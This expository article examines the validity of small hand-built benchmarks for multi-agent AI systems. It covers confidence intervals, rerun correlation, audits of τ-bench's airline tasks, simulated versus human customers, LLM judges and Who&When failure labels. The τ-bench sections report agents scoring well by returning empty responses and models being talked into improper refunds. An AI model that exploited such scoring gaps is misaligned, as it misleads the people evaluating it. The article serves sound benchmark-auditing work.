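# Validity of small hand-built benchmarks for multi-agent AI systems

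## Small multi-agent benchmarks and the meaning of validity

In a multi-agent system, two or more AI agents act on each other's messages or on a shared environment. Each agent is usually a large language model inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory, prompts and connections to other agents. Developers build such systems to write code, answer customers, negotiate and carry out long office tasks. Before relying on a system, they test it, most often with a benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a European Commission review of about 110 critical publications, defines a benchmark as a combination of test data and performance metrics that represents one or more tasks or abilities and gives researchers a common framework for comparing models. One fault it reports is one-time testing that leaves out how models interact with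 people and with other technical systems.

Many benchmarks for multi-agent systems contain only a few dozen cases, which researchers wrote by hand for their own studies. Researchers nevertheless draw conclusions from them about what agents can do, how safe agents are and how to govern them. Validity concerns whether such conclusions hold.

### A refund desk with thirty cases

In an invented example, an online shop's refund desk consists of two agents. The intake agent talks with the customer and looks up the order. The payments agent checks the request against the shop's policy and either sends the money or declines. To test the desk, the developers write 30 cases. In one, a customer wants her money back for a kettle she bought 34 days ago. The policy allows refunds within 30 days, or 60 for a defective item, and she doesn't mention that the kettle leaks until her third message.

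A case, or scenario, is one test situation, with its roles, task, environment and scoring rule. The environment here consists of the order database, the policy text, the payment tool and another language model that plays the customer. The scoring rule is that the desk passes if the database shows the right refund at the end and no other order has changed. A database cannot show whether a refusal was polite, so developers often use an LLM judge, a large language model that scores another system's output. They give it the trace, the step-by-step record of what the agents said and did during a run. The benchmark also needs a procedure that fixes the model versions, sampling settings, message limit, number of runs per case and treatment of runs that crash.

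The 30 cases are a hand-built benchmark, meaning that people wrote and selected them rather than sampling them from real use. There are so few largely because of the computation and money required. A multiple-choice question takes one call to a model, while the kettle case takes a call for nearly every message, and each call processes a longer conversation than the last. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, left out every multi-turn task to limit computation, and their study of 53 models still took about 1,050 hours on H200 processors. Expert labels are also expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, cite a contract-reading benchmark of 510 documents that law students and experienced attorneys labelled at an estimated cost of $2 million. They also observe that benchmarks for advanced reasoning, multi-turn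 tool use or specialist work often have only tens to hundreds of examples per task. Real records may not be available either, since a refund desk that has not yet opened has none, and a shop that has them may not want to publish conversations full of addresses and payment details.

### Four properties of a score

Suppose the desk passes 15 of the 30 cases. Construct validity is the degree to which that score measures what it is said to measure, here the correct handling of refunds. If the scoring program also requires a refund note in a particular format, and the desk fails four cases because of a missing field, the score partly measures formatting. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, explains that a construct, unlike a person's height, cannot be measured directly, so researchers infer it from indicators that each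 carry some error. A confusingly worded case is one source of error.

Reliability is the degree to which a score or ranking stays the same when developers repeat the measurement under comparable conditions. If a refund desk passes 15 cases on Monday and 20 on Tuesday with nothing changed, its score is unreliable, even if every case is a fair test of refund handling.

Representativeness is how well the cases reflect the range and frequency of the situations that a claim is about, and it can matter more than either. If 10 of the 30 cases are routine requests, of which the desk passes 9, and 20 are disputes, of which it passes 6, the desk scores 15 out of 30, or 50%. But if 90% of the shop's actual customers have routine requests, the same pass rates imply success on about 84% of real traffic (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%). The 50% score reflects the choice to include mostly disputes as much as it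 reflects the desk's ability.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for cases, models and settings outside the benchmark, such as another shop's policy, a newer model in the payments role, or customers who lie. Developers can argue for it, or they can check it through external validation, which tests the benchmark's findings against cases, people or data that the developers did not supply.

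How developers use the cases also affects how far the score can be trusted. Once they read the failures and rewrite the agents' prompts in response, the 30 cases have become a development set, meaning cases that builders may look at while designing or adjusting a system. A held-out set contains cases that the builders don't see until the system is final. In a frozen benchmark, the cases, scoring rules and procedure are all fixed before anyone tests a system. Some teams add cases through adversarial test generation, a search for inputs or situations in which the system fails. This search is good at finding faults, but the system's failure rate on the resulting cases is not an estimate of how often it will fail for customers.

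### Validity belongs to the claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon in question. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, likewise treats a score as support for an inference about a stated capability or safety property. On these accounts, validity depends on the conclusion people draw, so the same set of cases can support one claim but not another. For example, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school mathematics problems, generally valid for performance on such problems, but they are more reserved where readers stretch the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

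Different claims about the refund desk likewise need different evidence. One genuine success and a sound scoring rule are enough to show that the two agents can resolve a dispute involving a late-discovered defect. Showing that the desk handles half of all refund requests also requires representative cases, and the 84% above shows how far off that figure could be. Showing that two agents do better than one requires a comparison with a single agent, which the 30 results do not include. Thirty cases are also very few for showing that the desk never pays out to a fraudster, because such payouts are rare events.

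### What 15 out of 30 leaves open

Even when a claim fits the cases, the score is subject to sampling error, because another 30 cases of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook formula takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues tested this formula on simulated evaluations with known true rates, in sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even at 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when the observed rate is near 0% or 100%. For 29 successes in 30, the interval extends to 103%, and for 30 in 30 it has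 zero width, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be 100%.

They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses the Wilson interval for the same reason, since its sets of tasks are small and many of its rates lie near zero. With $k$ successes in $n$ cases and $z = 1.96$, the interval is

$$\frac{k+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}$$

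For the refund desk, $k$ is 15 and $n$ is 30. The first term is 16.92 / 33.84, or 0.5, and the part after the ± is 0.168, so the interval runs from about 33% to 67%. The result is roughly compatible with a desk that satisfies anywhere from one in three customers to two in three. For 29 successes, the Wilson interval is 83% to 99%, which stays below 100%.

Comparisons between two versions of the desk have the same problem, although running both on the same cases helps. Suppose a new prompt raises the score from 15 to 20 because the desk now passes 8 cases it used to fail and fails 3 it used to pass. Only those 11 cases help show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 3 would occur by chance about 23% of the time.

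All of these calculations treat the cases as random draws from some larger population, but nobody drew the refund cases at random. The interval therefore reflects only random sampling variation and does not widen to account for an author's preference for disputes or a faulty scoring rule.

### Repeated runs are not new cases

Language models give varying answers, so careful developers run each case several times. But runs of the same case resemble each other, because a policy clause that misleads the payments agent once will probably mislead it again. Three runs of the 30 cases produce 90 results that are not independent, so putting 90 into the formula makes the interval too narrow. With 45 successes, it would shrink to 40–60%.

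The within-case correlation, written ρ, expresses this resemblance. It is 0 if two runs of one case are no more alike than runs of different cases, and 1 if every case either always passes or always fails. Take $m$ runs of a case, each with variance $\sigma^2$. If the runs were independent, their average would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. With correlation ρ between each pair, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

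The factor in brackets is the design effect, which *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. For three runs per case and a correlation of 0.8, it is 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6, so the 90 runs are equivalent to about 35 independent cases (90 / 2.6). The interval is then about 34–66%, barely narrower than with one run per case. Ten runs per case would be equivalent to 37 independent cases, and no number of reruns could raise this above 37.5 (30 / 0.8).

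A correlation of 0.8 is not far-fetched. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times each under two prompts. Among the 14 models with consistent settings the median within-problem correlation was 0.744, with a range from 0.59 to 0.95. On average a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. An interval that pooled the runs was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, and unlimited reruns would have narrowed the correct interval by only 14% for the median model. (Their "design effect" of 1.99 is the square root of the factor above, because it refers to the width of the interval and not to the variance.)

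If the claim is only about the 99 problems themselves, pooling errs in the other direction, and the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been. This is because differences in difficulty between problems no longer add random variation. A developer who wants to know how reliably the desk handles these particular 30 cases should rerun them.

It is uncertain how well the correlation of 0.744 applies to agents. Zhou and colleagues studied single-turn coding at a low sampling temperature, which keeps a model's answers fairly uniform, and they say that multi-turn and tool-using systems need separate treatment. In a conversation between two agents, a chance remark early on can make two runs diverge, which would lower the correlation. Researchers can measure the correlation for their own agents, and Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem were enough for a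 usable estimate.

Agent studies do pool their runs. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) ran 50 tasks five times each. It reports a Wilson interval for all 250 task-runs and a second interval computed from the five run averages. The second interval reflects variation between runs of the same 50 tasks, so neither fully accounts for the choice of tasks. If repeated runs of a task were as correlated as Zhou and colleagues found for code, the 250 runs would provide about as much information as 63 independent tasks.

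Cases that differ only on the surface raise the same difficulty. Qiu used mathematics problems in which many variants share a template, with the names and numbers changed. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. Templates accounted for roughly three quarters of the variance in success. Success was much less correlated among coding tasks from the same software repository, at about 0.04.

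Developers of hand-built benchmarks often write variants of the same story, because good stories are hard to invent. If the 30 refund cases were six stories in five versions each, and the versions were as alike as Qiu's templates, they would give about as much information as eight independent cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended standard errors that allow for such clusters, but Bowyer and colleagues found that on small sets the resulting confidence intervals also missed their stated coverage. With so few stories, a better formula is of limited help, and the developers need to write more stories.

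### What 445 benchmark papers did

Bean and colleagues have the broadest evidence on whether benchmark authors consider these issues. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, which they had checked against human labels on 50 articles, then screened those for relevance and kept 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining articles and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

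Only 16.0% of the 445 benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so a paper that reported the refund desk's 33–67% interval would be unusual. Convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is easily available, was more common. The review's results section says that 12.3% of benchmarks relied on it exclusively and another 27.0% used it in part, though the recommendations give the total as 27.0%. The review found at least some random sampling in 17.1%. Authors wrote new items by hand in 43.3% of benchmarks, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About half of the papers, 53.4%, offered evidence that their benchmark measured what they said it did.

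These shares depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it covers benchmarks for language models in general, so the rates for multi-agent benchmarks could be higher or lower.

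Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark developers should define the phenomenon, measure it and as little else as possible, choose items that represent the range of the task, and acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse. They should prepare for contamination, the leak of test items into a model's training data, by holding some items back. They should also compare models statistically, study the errors, and argue openly for the benchmark's construct validity. For the refund desk, the advice on errors may be the easiest to follow. Reading 15 failed traces takes an afternoon and would show whether the desk misread the policy or only got the format of the refund note wrong. Bean and colleagues also point out that a small, well-sampled set can have higher construct validity than a large one, which is encouraging for people with small budgets.

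### Evidence from other benchmarks

Psychologists have long checked what a test measures by comparing it with other tests. Scores on two tests of the same property should correlate (convergent evidence), and they should correlate more strongly than scores on tests of different properties (discriminant evidence). For example, five versions of the refund desk might rank in one order on the 30 cases. A similar ranking on another firm's refund test would be convergent evidence. If the versions also ranked in that order on a vocabulary quiz, the 30 cases might be measuring general model quality.

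Desai and colleagues applied this reasoning to 56 capability and safety benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure and compared how the 53 models ranked, setting aside eight benchmarks with saturated scores or formatting problems. Rankings on safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Rankings on capability benchmarks agreed well, but about as well across labels such as knowledge and reasoning as within them. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported measure of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ's questions describe ambiguous situations in which the right answer is that nobody can tell, so a model can fail through prejudice or poor reasoning.

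Whether two benchmarks both used an LLM judge predicted the similarity of their rankings better than whether they targeted the same concept. This is relevant to multi-agent tests, where an LLM judge often reads the traces. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that weak agreement among safety benchmarks does not prove any of them bad, because a word such as "bias" may cover several distinct properties.

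Differences in general ability complicate all such comparisons. Kearns, who also co-wrote the review of 445 benchmarks, argues that statistical models borrowed from psychology tend to produce "capability" estimates that largely reflect the size of the language model. In his alternative, size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, with an allowance for measurement error. He reports that it fitted data from a large public leaderboard better than the psychological model did, and that it predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than a rival based on scaling laws, which relate a language model's size to its performance.

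Both methods need many models and many benchmarks, which a new multi-agent test typically lacks. As an inexpensive start, Desai and colleagues suggest running some of their 53 models on the new benchmark and comparing the rankings with their released scores. For the refund desk, this could show that the 30 cases merely reproduce a ranking by reasoning ability. Convergent evidence would be harder to get because the released scores come from single-turn tasks and include no other test of two agents working together.

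## Fifty airline tasks in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks ("task" is the paper's word for a case). The airline agent does much the same work as the refund desk. Fifty tasks are few enough for one person to read, and several groups have since gone through them and found faults in the tasks, the scoring and the simulated customers.

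### A database and an answer key

The airline is simulated by a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent receives a written policy and 13 tools. Six of the tools change the database, for example by booking or cancelling a flight, and the others look up information, do arithmetic or transfer the customer to a human. The policy covers baggage, payment, changes and refunds, and some of its rules depend on cabin class and membership tier. The tools block some violations of the policy, but an agent that misreads it can still commit others.

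Another language model, GPT-4 in the original version, plays the customer. Its instruction, which the agent cannot see, describes who the customer is, what they want and which options they prefer. Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction, ran a trial with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, read the trace and revised the wording until they saw no ambiguity. They wanted each task to have exactly one correct final database. They describe the small number of tasks as a deliberate choice of quality over quantity.

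After the conversation, a program computes the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one in the answer key, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the key lists, and 0 otherwise. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and to know how much two options would save her. The agent must make the right return, and its messages must include 54.04 and 41.64. This scoring is fast and needs no LLM judge. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 does not guarantee good service, because an agent that makes the return without asking for confirmation breaks the policy and still passes.

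τ-bench also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent passes a task in all $k$ runs. For a task with $c$ passes in $n$ runs, the estimate is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, averaged over tasks. A task that an agent passes in four runs out of five contributes 0.8 to pass^1, 0.6 to pass^2 and 0 to pass^5. GPT-4o, the best model tested, had a pass^1 of 61.2% on the retail tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

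### Two agents in every conversation

A language model plays the customer, so each test is an interaction between two agents, and the customer's decisions affect the final database. In one retail run, the agent recommended the wrong lamp and the customer accepted it without checking its features, so the agent failed. A more careful customer might have caught the mistake. The score therefore measures the two models together, and changing the customer model may change it.

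*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the customer tools too. In its new telecom domain, the agent works on the phone company's records while the customer operates a simulated phone with 30 tools, including one that toggles airplane mode. To restore mobile data, the agent may have to enable roaming on the line and talk the customer through changing settings on the phone. *τ²-Bench* models this as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which players who each see only part of a shared situation act in turn and receive a common reward.

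Unlike the airline tasks, the telecom tasks come from a program that combines small problems. Each problem has functions that create the fault, fix it and check the repair, so the program can verify that a task is solvable. The program produced 2,285 tasks, of which Barres and colleagues kept 114. They also ran the agents without a customer, giving them control of all the tools. Comparing these runs with those in which the agents had to guide a customer separates the difficulty of the interaction from that of the repair. Pass^1 was around 20% lower with a customer.

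### The agent that did nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%), more than the GPT-4o agent did.

In some tasks, the right outcome is to change nothing. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes one from τ²-bench in which a customer asks the airline to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow the agent to cancel. The answer key contains no action that changes the database. Under the 2024 scoring rule, an agent that looks up the booking, explains the policy and refuses leaves the database unchanged, so $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1. If the key lists no required information, $r_{\text{output}}$ is also 1, and the reward is 1 × 1 = 1. An agent that never answers gets the same reward because it also leaves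 the database unchanged. An agent that cancels the reservation gets 0 × 1 = 0.

The empty agent passes the same 19 tasks every time, so its pass^8 is also 38%. Measuring consistency does not expose it.

GPT-4o could complete bookings and the empty agent could not, so none of this shows that GPT-4o was worse at the job. Yao and colleagues also have evidence that the score depends on whether an agent knows the rules. When they removed the policy from GPT-4o's prompt, its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. An agent can fail any of the 19 tasks only by changing the database. Assuming that both teams used the same version of the tasks, GPT-4o without the policy must have made a wrong change in at least 70% of its attempts at those 19, even if all its passes came from them. The airline score can therefore reveal an agent that gives customers whatever they ask for, but it cannot distinguish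 an agent that refuses a request for good reason from one that does nothing.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a sound result. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the score correctly shows whether the agent succeeded. They classify the empty agent's passes as a failure of task validity, because it passes without any knowledge of ticketing rules. The passes could equally count as a failure of outcome validity, since few airlines would consider a task successful if the customer got no reply.

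Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns the two conditions into items for a reviewer to check and adds a third part on reporting. For task validity, the reviewer checks whether each task starts from a clean environment, whether the agent could access the answers, and whether anyone has verified the answer key. For benchmarks that score a final state, the reviewer checks whether the key covers every state a successful agent could reach, and whether the target is complex enough that a trivial action can't produce it. The 19 airline tasks fail this last item.

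Zhu and colleagues based the checklist on 17 widely used agent benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience, then applied it to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had limitations in reporting. On SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write efficient code for graphics processors, overstated success by 31 percentage points because its automatically generated test inputs missed errors. Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reducing an overestimate by 33 points.

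The ten benchmarks were chosen for popularity and for coverage of different skills, so the seven-in-ten rate does not carry over to benchmarks in general. Small benchmarks that only their authors have used could be worse, because fewer people have looked for faults in them.

### Four audits of the same tasks

The opposite fault, a task that fails an agent for correct work, was even more common. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined airline traces from 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse. Two LLM judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read failed runs alongside the policy and answer key and decided whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. The researchers then checked each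 task by hand.

Errors were found in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the customer. The other eight had database or grading errors, such as a cabin-upgrade tool that changed only the price.

Removing those 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 of the 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply an average of 1.6% on the faulty tasks ((20.8 × 50 − 40.0 × 25) / 25), so the agents rarely passed any consistently. But the search started from tasks with low scores, and dropping such tasks raises an average whether or not they are faulty. The 40.0% also does not directly show how the agents would have done on the faulty tasks if they had been repaired.

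A team at Amazon had already audited the same tasks by hand, but Kirgis and colleagues learned of this only after finishing their own analysis. They compared their own list of 25 with that audit and with each LLM judge's verdicts.

| Audit | Tasks flagged | Flagged tasks that are on the list of 25 (precision) | Share of the 25 found (recall) | Agreement over all 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, by hand | 24 | 83% | 80% | 82% |
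| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% | 80% |

The list contains exactly half of the tasks, so an auditor who flagged tasks at random would agree with it 50% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement is 0.64 between the two human audits, 0.60 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the list, and 0.44 between GPT-5 and the list. The two human teams flagged 20 tasks in common, and at least one team flagged 29, so between 40% and 58% of the tasks are faulty, depending on whether one counts tasks flagged by both teams or by either. Yao and colleagues had revised these tasks repeatedly while reading traces, so the faults are not a sign of unusual carelessness.

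The LLM judges' rubric required them to set aside any run that had passed. They could therefore find tasks that score correct work as a failure, but not tasks that score incorrect work as a pass. The empty agent's passing a task would have given them no reason to flag it.

Kirgis and colleagues also asked whether scores on the sound tasks predict how well an agent handles pushy customers. In 13 of the 25 tasks, the customer is told to press for a policy exception. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to be talked into an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Thirteen tasks are too few to rank the models, but a difference that large is a good reason to measure resistance to persuasion separately.

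### Simulated customers and human ones

A correct answer key is of little use if the simulated customer makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues report an error rate for the simulated customer of 40% in retail, including 12% with critical errors, and 16% in telecom, including 6% with critical errors. They attribute the lower rates in telecom to the customer's tools, which tie its answers to the state of the simulated phone.

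A simulated customer can also follow its instructions and still behave unlike a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people online to play the customer across all 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same agent throughout. Three separate groups each covered the full set of tasks, which showed how much people differ from one another. The researchers also tested 31 language models as the customer.

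They summarised the results in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. Four of its six components compare behaviour in the conversation: style, the amount of information per message, requests for clarification and reactions to the agent's errors. The fifth compares the agent's success rates, and the sixth compares ratings from a questionnaire after the conversation. People scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The simulated customers were more cooperative than people, gave more of their information at the start and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode" in which agents succeed more often than they do with people.

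The component closest to the benchmark's own score shows a smaller gap than the overall index. It groups tasks into five levels of difficulty and averages the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. The difference was 8.1 percentage points between groups of people, 9.6 with GPT-4o as the customer, and 17.2 with the newer GPT-5.1. GPT-4o's conversational style scored only 31.5 for similarity to people, who scored 87.4 among themselves, so a model can evidently produce similar success rates without sounding like a person. A newer model also isn't necessarily a better stand-in.

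The participants were also playing a part, working from written instructions with no trip or money of their own at stake, so actual passengers could differ from them too. The study used the original tasks, including the faulty ones. This is fair for comparing the two kinds of customer, since both face the same tasks, but it makes the success rates limited evidence about a corrected benchmark. Zhou and colleagues also found that the benchmark's pass-or-fail result had little relation to how people rated the service.

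### Answer keys against LLM judges

A deployed agent has no answer key, so companies often have an LLM judge read the transcripts. Im tested whether an LLM judge and an answer key give the same results, using 2,160 τ²-bench conversations from 50 airline and 40 retail tasks, with two agent models, four configurations of safety checks and three runs of each combination. Four evaluators scored every conversation: the benchmark's answer key, an LLM judge, the same judge with the policy document, and a simple rule that checks only whether the agent changed the database and whether the key expected any change. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations.

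When run twice on the same conversation, the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the answer key on only 56.2% of conversations. It was highly reliable but measured something different from the key. Of the 1,007 conversations that failed under the key, the judge passed 929.

Weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations, the human labels agreed with the key on task success in 82% of cases and with the judge in 58%. Judged by the human labels, the key wrongly passed the agent in 7% of all conversations and wrongly failed it in 11%.

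In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent had made a forbidden change, such as the cancellation described earlier. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy document. A stronger judge passed six, and when Im gave it the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations. The simple rule also caught all 11, but it was bound to, because Im counted a conversation among them only if the agent had changed the database when, according to the key, it should have stayed the same, and the rule detects just that. A more informative comparison uses the 53 conversations in which the people found that the agent was wrong to change the database or to leave it alone. The key failed 40 of these and the simple rule 24, while four versions of the standard judge each failed between six and nine.

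The human labels also have weaknesses. The two annotators, Im and a colleague, worked for the same organisation. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.69 for task success but only 0.31 for policy compliance, even after they met to align their criteria. On compliance, none of the four evaluators matched the human labels better than a rule that labels every conversation compliant.

### Repairs and current scores

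τ-bench has undergone revisions since its release. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, checked a revised version while adapting it into Japanese and found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were still invalid. In one kind of faulty task, the customer has several payment cards and no instruction about which to use, so an agent matches the answer key only by luck.

They repaired six such airline tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.8% on these in English before the repair and 77.8% in Japanese after it. Translation is unlikely to explain the rise, because on the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair, it did worse in Japanese than in English (85.4% against 95.1%). This is more direct evidence than the earlier audit could provide that faulty tasks had lowered scores below what models' ability warranted. Several weak models did not improve, as one would expect if the repaired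 tasks require skill.

Yano and colleagues also found that the revised benchmark had introduced a new way for agents to score well by returning nothing. It treated empty responses and malformed tool calls as technical faults, retried them up to three times, and then left the runs out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended half of its 150 airline runs with empty responses and still scored 93.3%. With such runs counted as failures, it scored 28.7%. J-tau counts them as failures, so an agent that returns nothing can no longer pass. But an agent that refused every request would still pass any refusal task that checks only the database.

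GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 both score 87.3% on the English airline tasks when the scoring is corrected but the invalid tasks are still included. On the Japanese version, Claude Fable 5 scores 90.7%, GLM-5.2 89.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 84.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.3%. These scores are far above the 35.2% reported in 2024, but 50 tasks are too few to rank the leaders with any confidence. The 95% Wilson interval for 44 passes out of 50 runs from about 76% to 94%, which includes all five models' scores.

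At this level, many of the remaining failures also come from faults outside the agent. GLM-5.2 failed 16 of 150 airline runs on J-tau. An LLM judge attributed seven failures to the agent, five to the simulated customer and four to the evaluation itself. GLM-5.2's score may have benefited because it also plays the customer in J-tau and Yano and colleagues used it to check whether tasks were solvable.

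Even a fully repaired version of the benchmark could not measure how often an agent would fail an airline's customers. Yao and colleagues invented the requests and simplified the policy, so the large share of requests that an agent should refuse reflects their choices, not records of what passengers ask for. Comparing final databases also misses policy violations along the way. Im cites a study of τ²-bench's airline tasks in which 8–17% of database changes broke the policy even though the final state matched the answer key.

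### Can models audit the tasks?

Manual audits take time, and *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using language models for the first check. Its system, BenchGuard, has a model compare a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and environment, along with traces if available, and report contradictions. In one case it found, the instructions required drugs to be listed in chemical notation, but the scoring script searched for drug names. A human expert then decides which findings are right.

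The best test of its recall used 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench. Experts had independently revised 17 of them, and Tu and colleagues split these revisions into 24 issues. Five models together found 20 of the issues, a recall of 83.3%, for less than $15 in total. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13, or 54.2%. With so few issues, the Wilson interval for the pooled recall is wide, from about 64% to 93%. The five models also produced 383 findings, including duplicates. Many matched none of the experts' revisions, but reviewing those took less than an hour. Some of the unmatched findings may be faults that the experts missed, so the precision is unknown.

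Tu and colleagues did not test BenchGuard on τ-bench and leave interactive tool use for future work. The nearest evidence for the airline tasks comes from two LLM audits by Kirgis and colleagues, which had higher recall but used traces of failed runs. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 together flagged 39 of the 50 tasks, so a person who reviewed only those would have skipped 11. With a benchmark this small, it makes more sense to read every task and use the models as a second check. The developers can also run an agent that returns nothing and one that always refuses, and publish both scores with the other results.

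## Hand-labelled failures in Who&When and its successors

The audits of τ-bench separated failures caused by the benchmark from failures caused by the agent. To repair a system of several agents, a developer also needs to know which agent caused the failure and at which step. Failure attribution is the task of identifying both from the trace of a failed run. For example, if the refund desk turns away the customer with the leaking kettle, the intake agent may have left the leak out of its summary, or the payments agent may have misread the 60-day rule.

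*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which humans labelled the agent and the step that caused the failure. LLM judges are scored on whether they find the same agent and step, so their scores mean little unless the human labels are sound.

### How people labelled Who&When

Zhang and colleagues define the responsible step by a thought experiment. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the mistaken action of agent $i$ at step $t$ with a correct one, let the later steps adjust, and call the new run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is a decisive error if

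$$Z(\tau)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0$$

When a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts.

The questions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two public benchmarks for AI assistants that browse the web and use tools. An algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled a team of GPT-4o agents for each of 126 questions, and these runs last 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system of five agents, and last up to 130 steps. Zhang and colleagues count 127 systems, but CaptainAgent assembled 126 of them.

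Three experts divided the runs among themselves. For each run they named one agent and one step, wrote down the reason, and marked whether they were certain. They discussed the 15–30% of labels they were uncertain about until all three agreed, and then each expert checked a colleague's work. The labelling took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run.

The written guideline is looser than the definition. Annotators pick the agent they hold directly responsible and are told to "allow for some subjectivity". If several agents erred, they choose the one with the most serious mistake, whereas under the definition they would choose the one with the earliest decisive mistake. If no agent made an obvious mistake, they must still name one. The procedure doesn't include rerunning the system with the mistake corrected, so the labels are expert opinions about what would have happened.

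### First results

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge in three ways. It read the whole trace at once, read it step by step until it saw an error, or repeatedly chose which half contained the error. The table gives the percentage of runs in which its judgement matched the label when it was also given the correct answer to the question.

| Method | Agent, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, generated teams | Step, Magentic-One |
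|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Whole trace at once | 54.3 | 55.2 | 12.5 | 5.3 |
| Repeated halving | 44.1 | 51.7 | 24.0 | 6.9 |
| Step by step | 35.2 | 34.5 | 25.5 | 7.0 |

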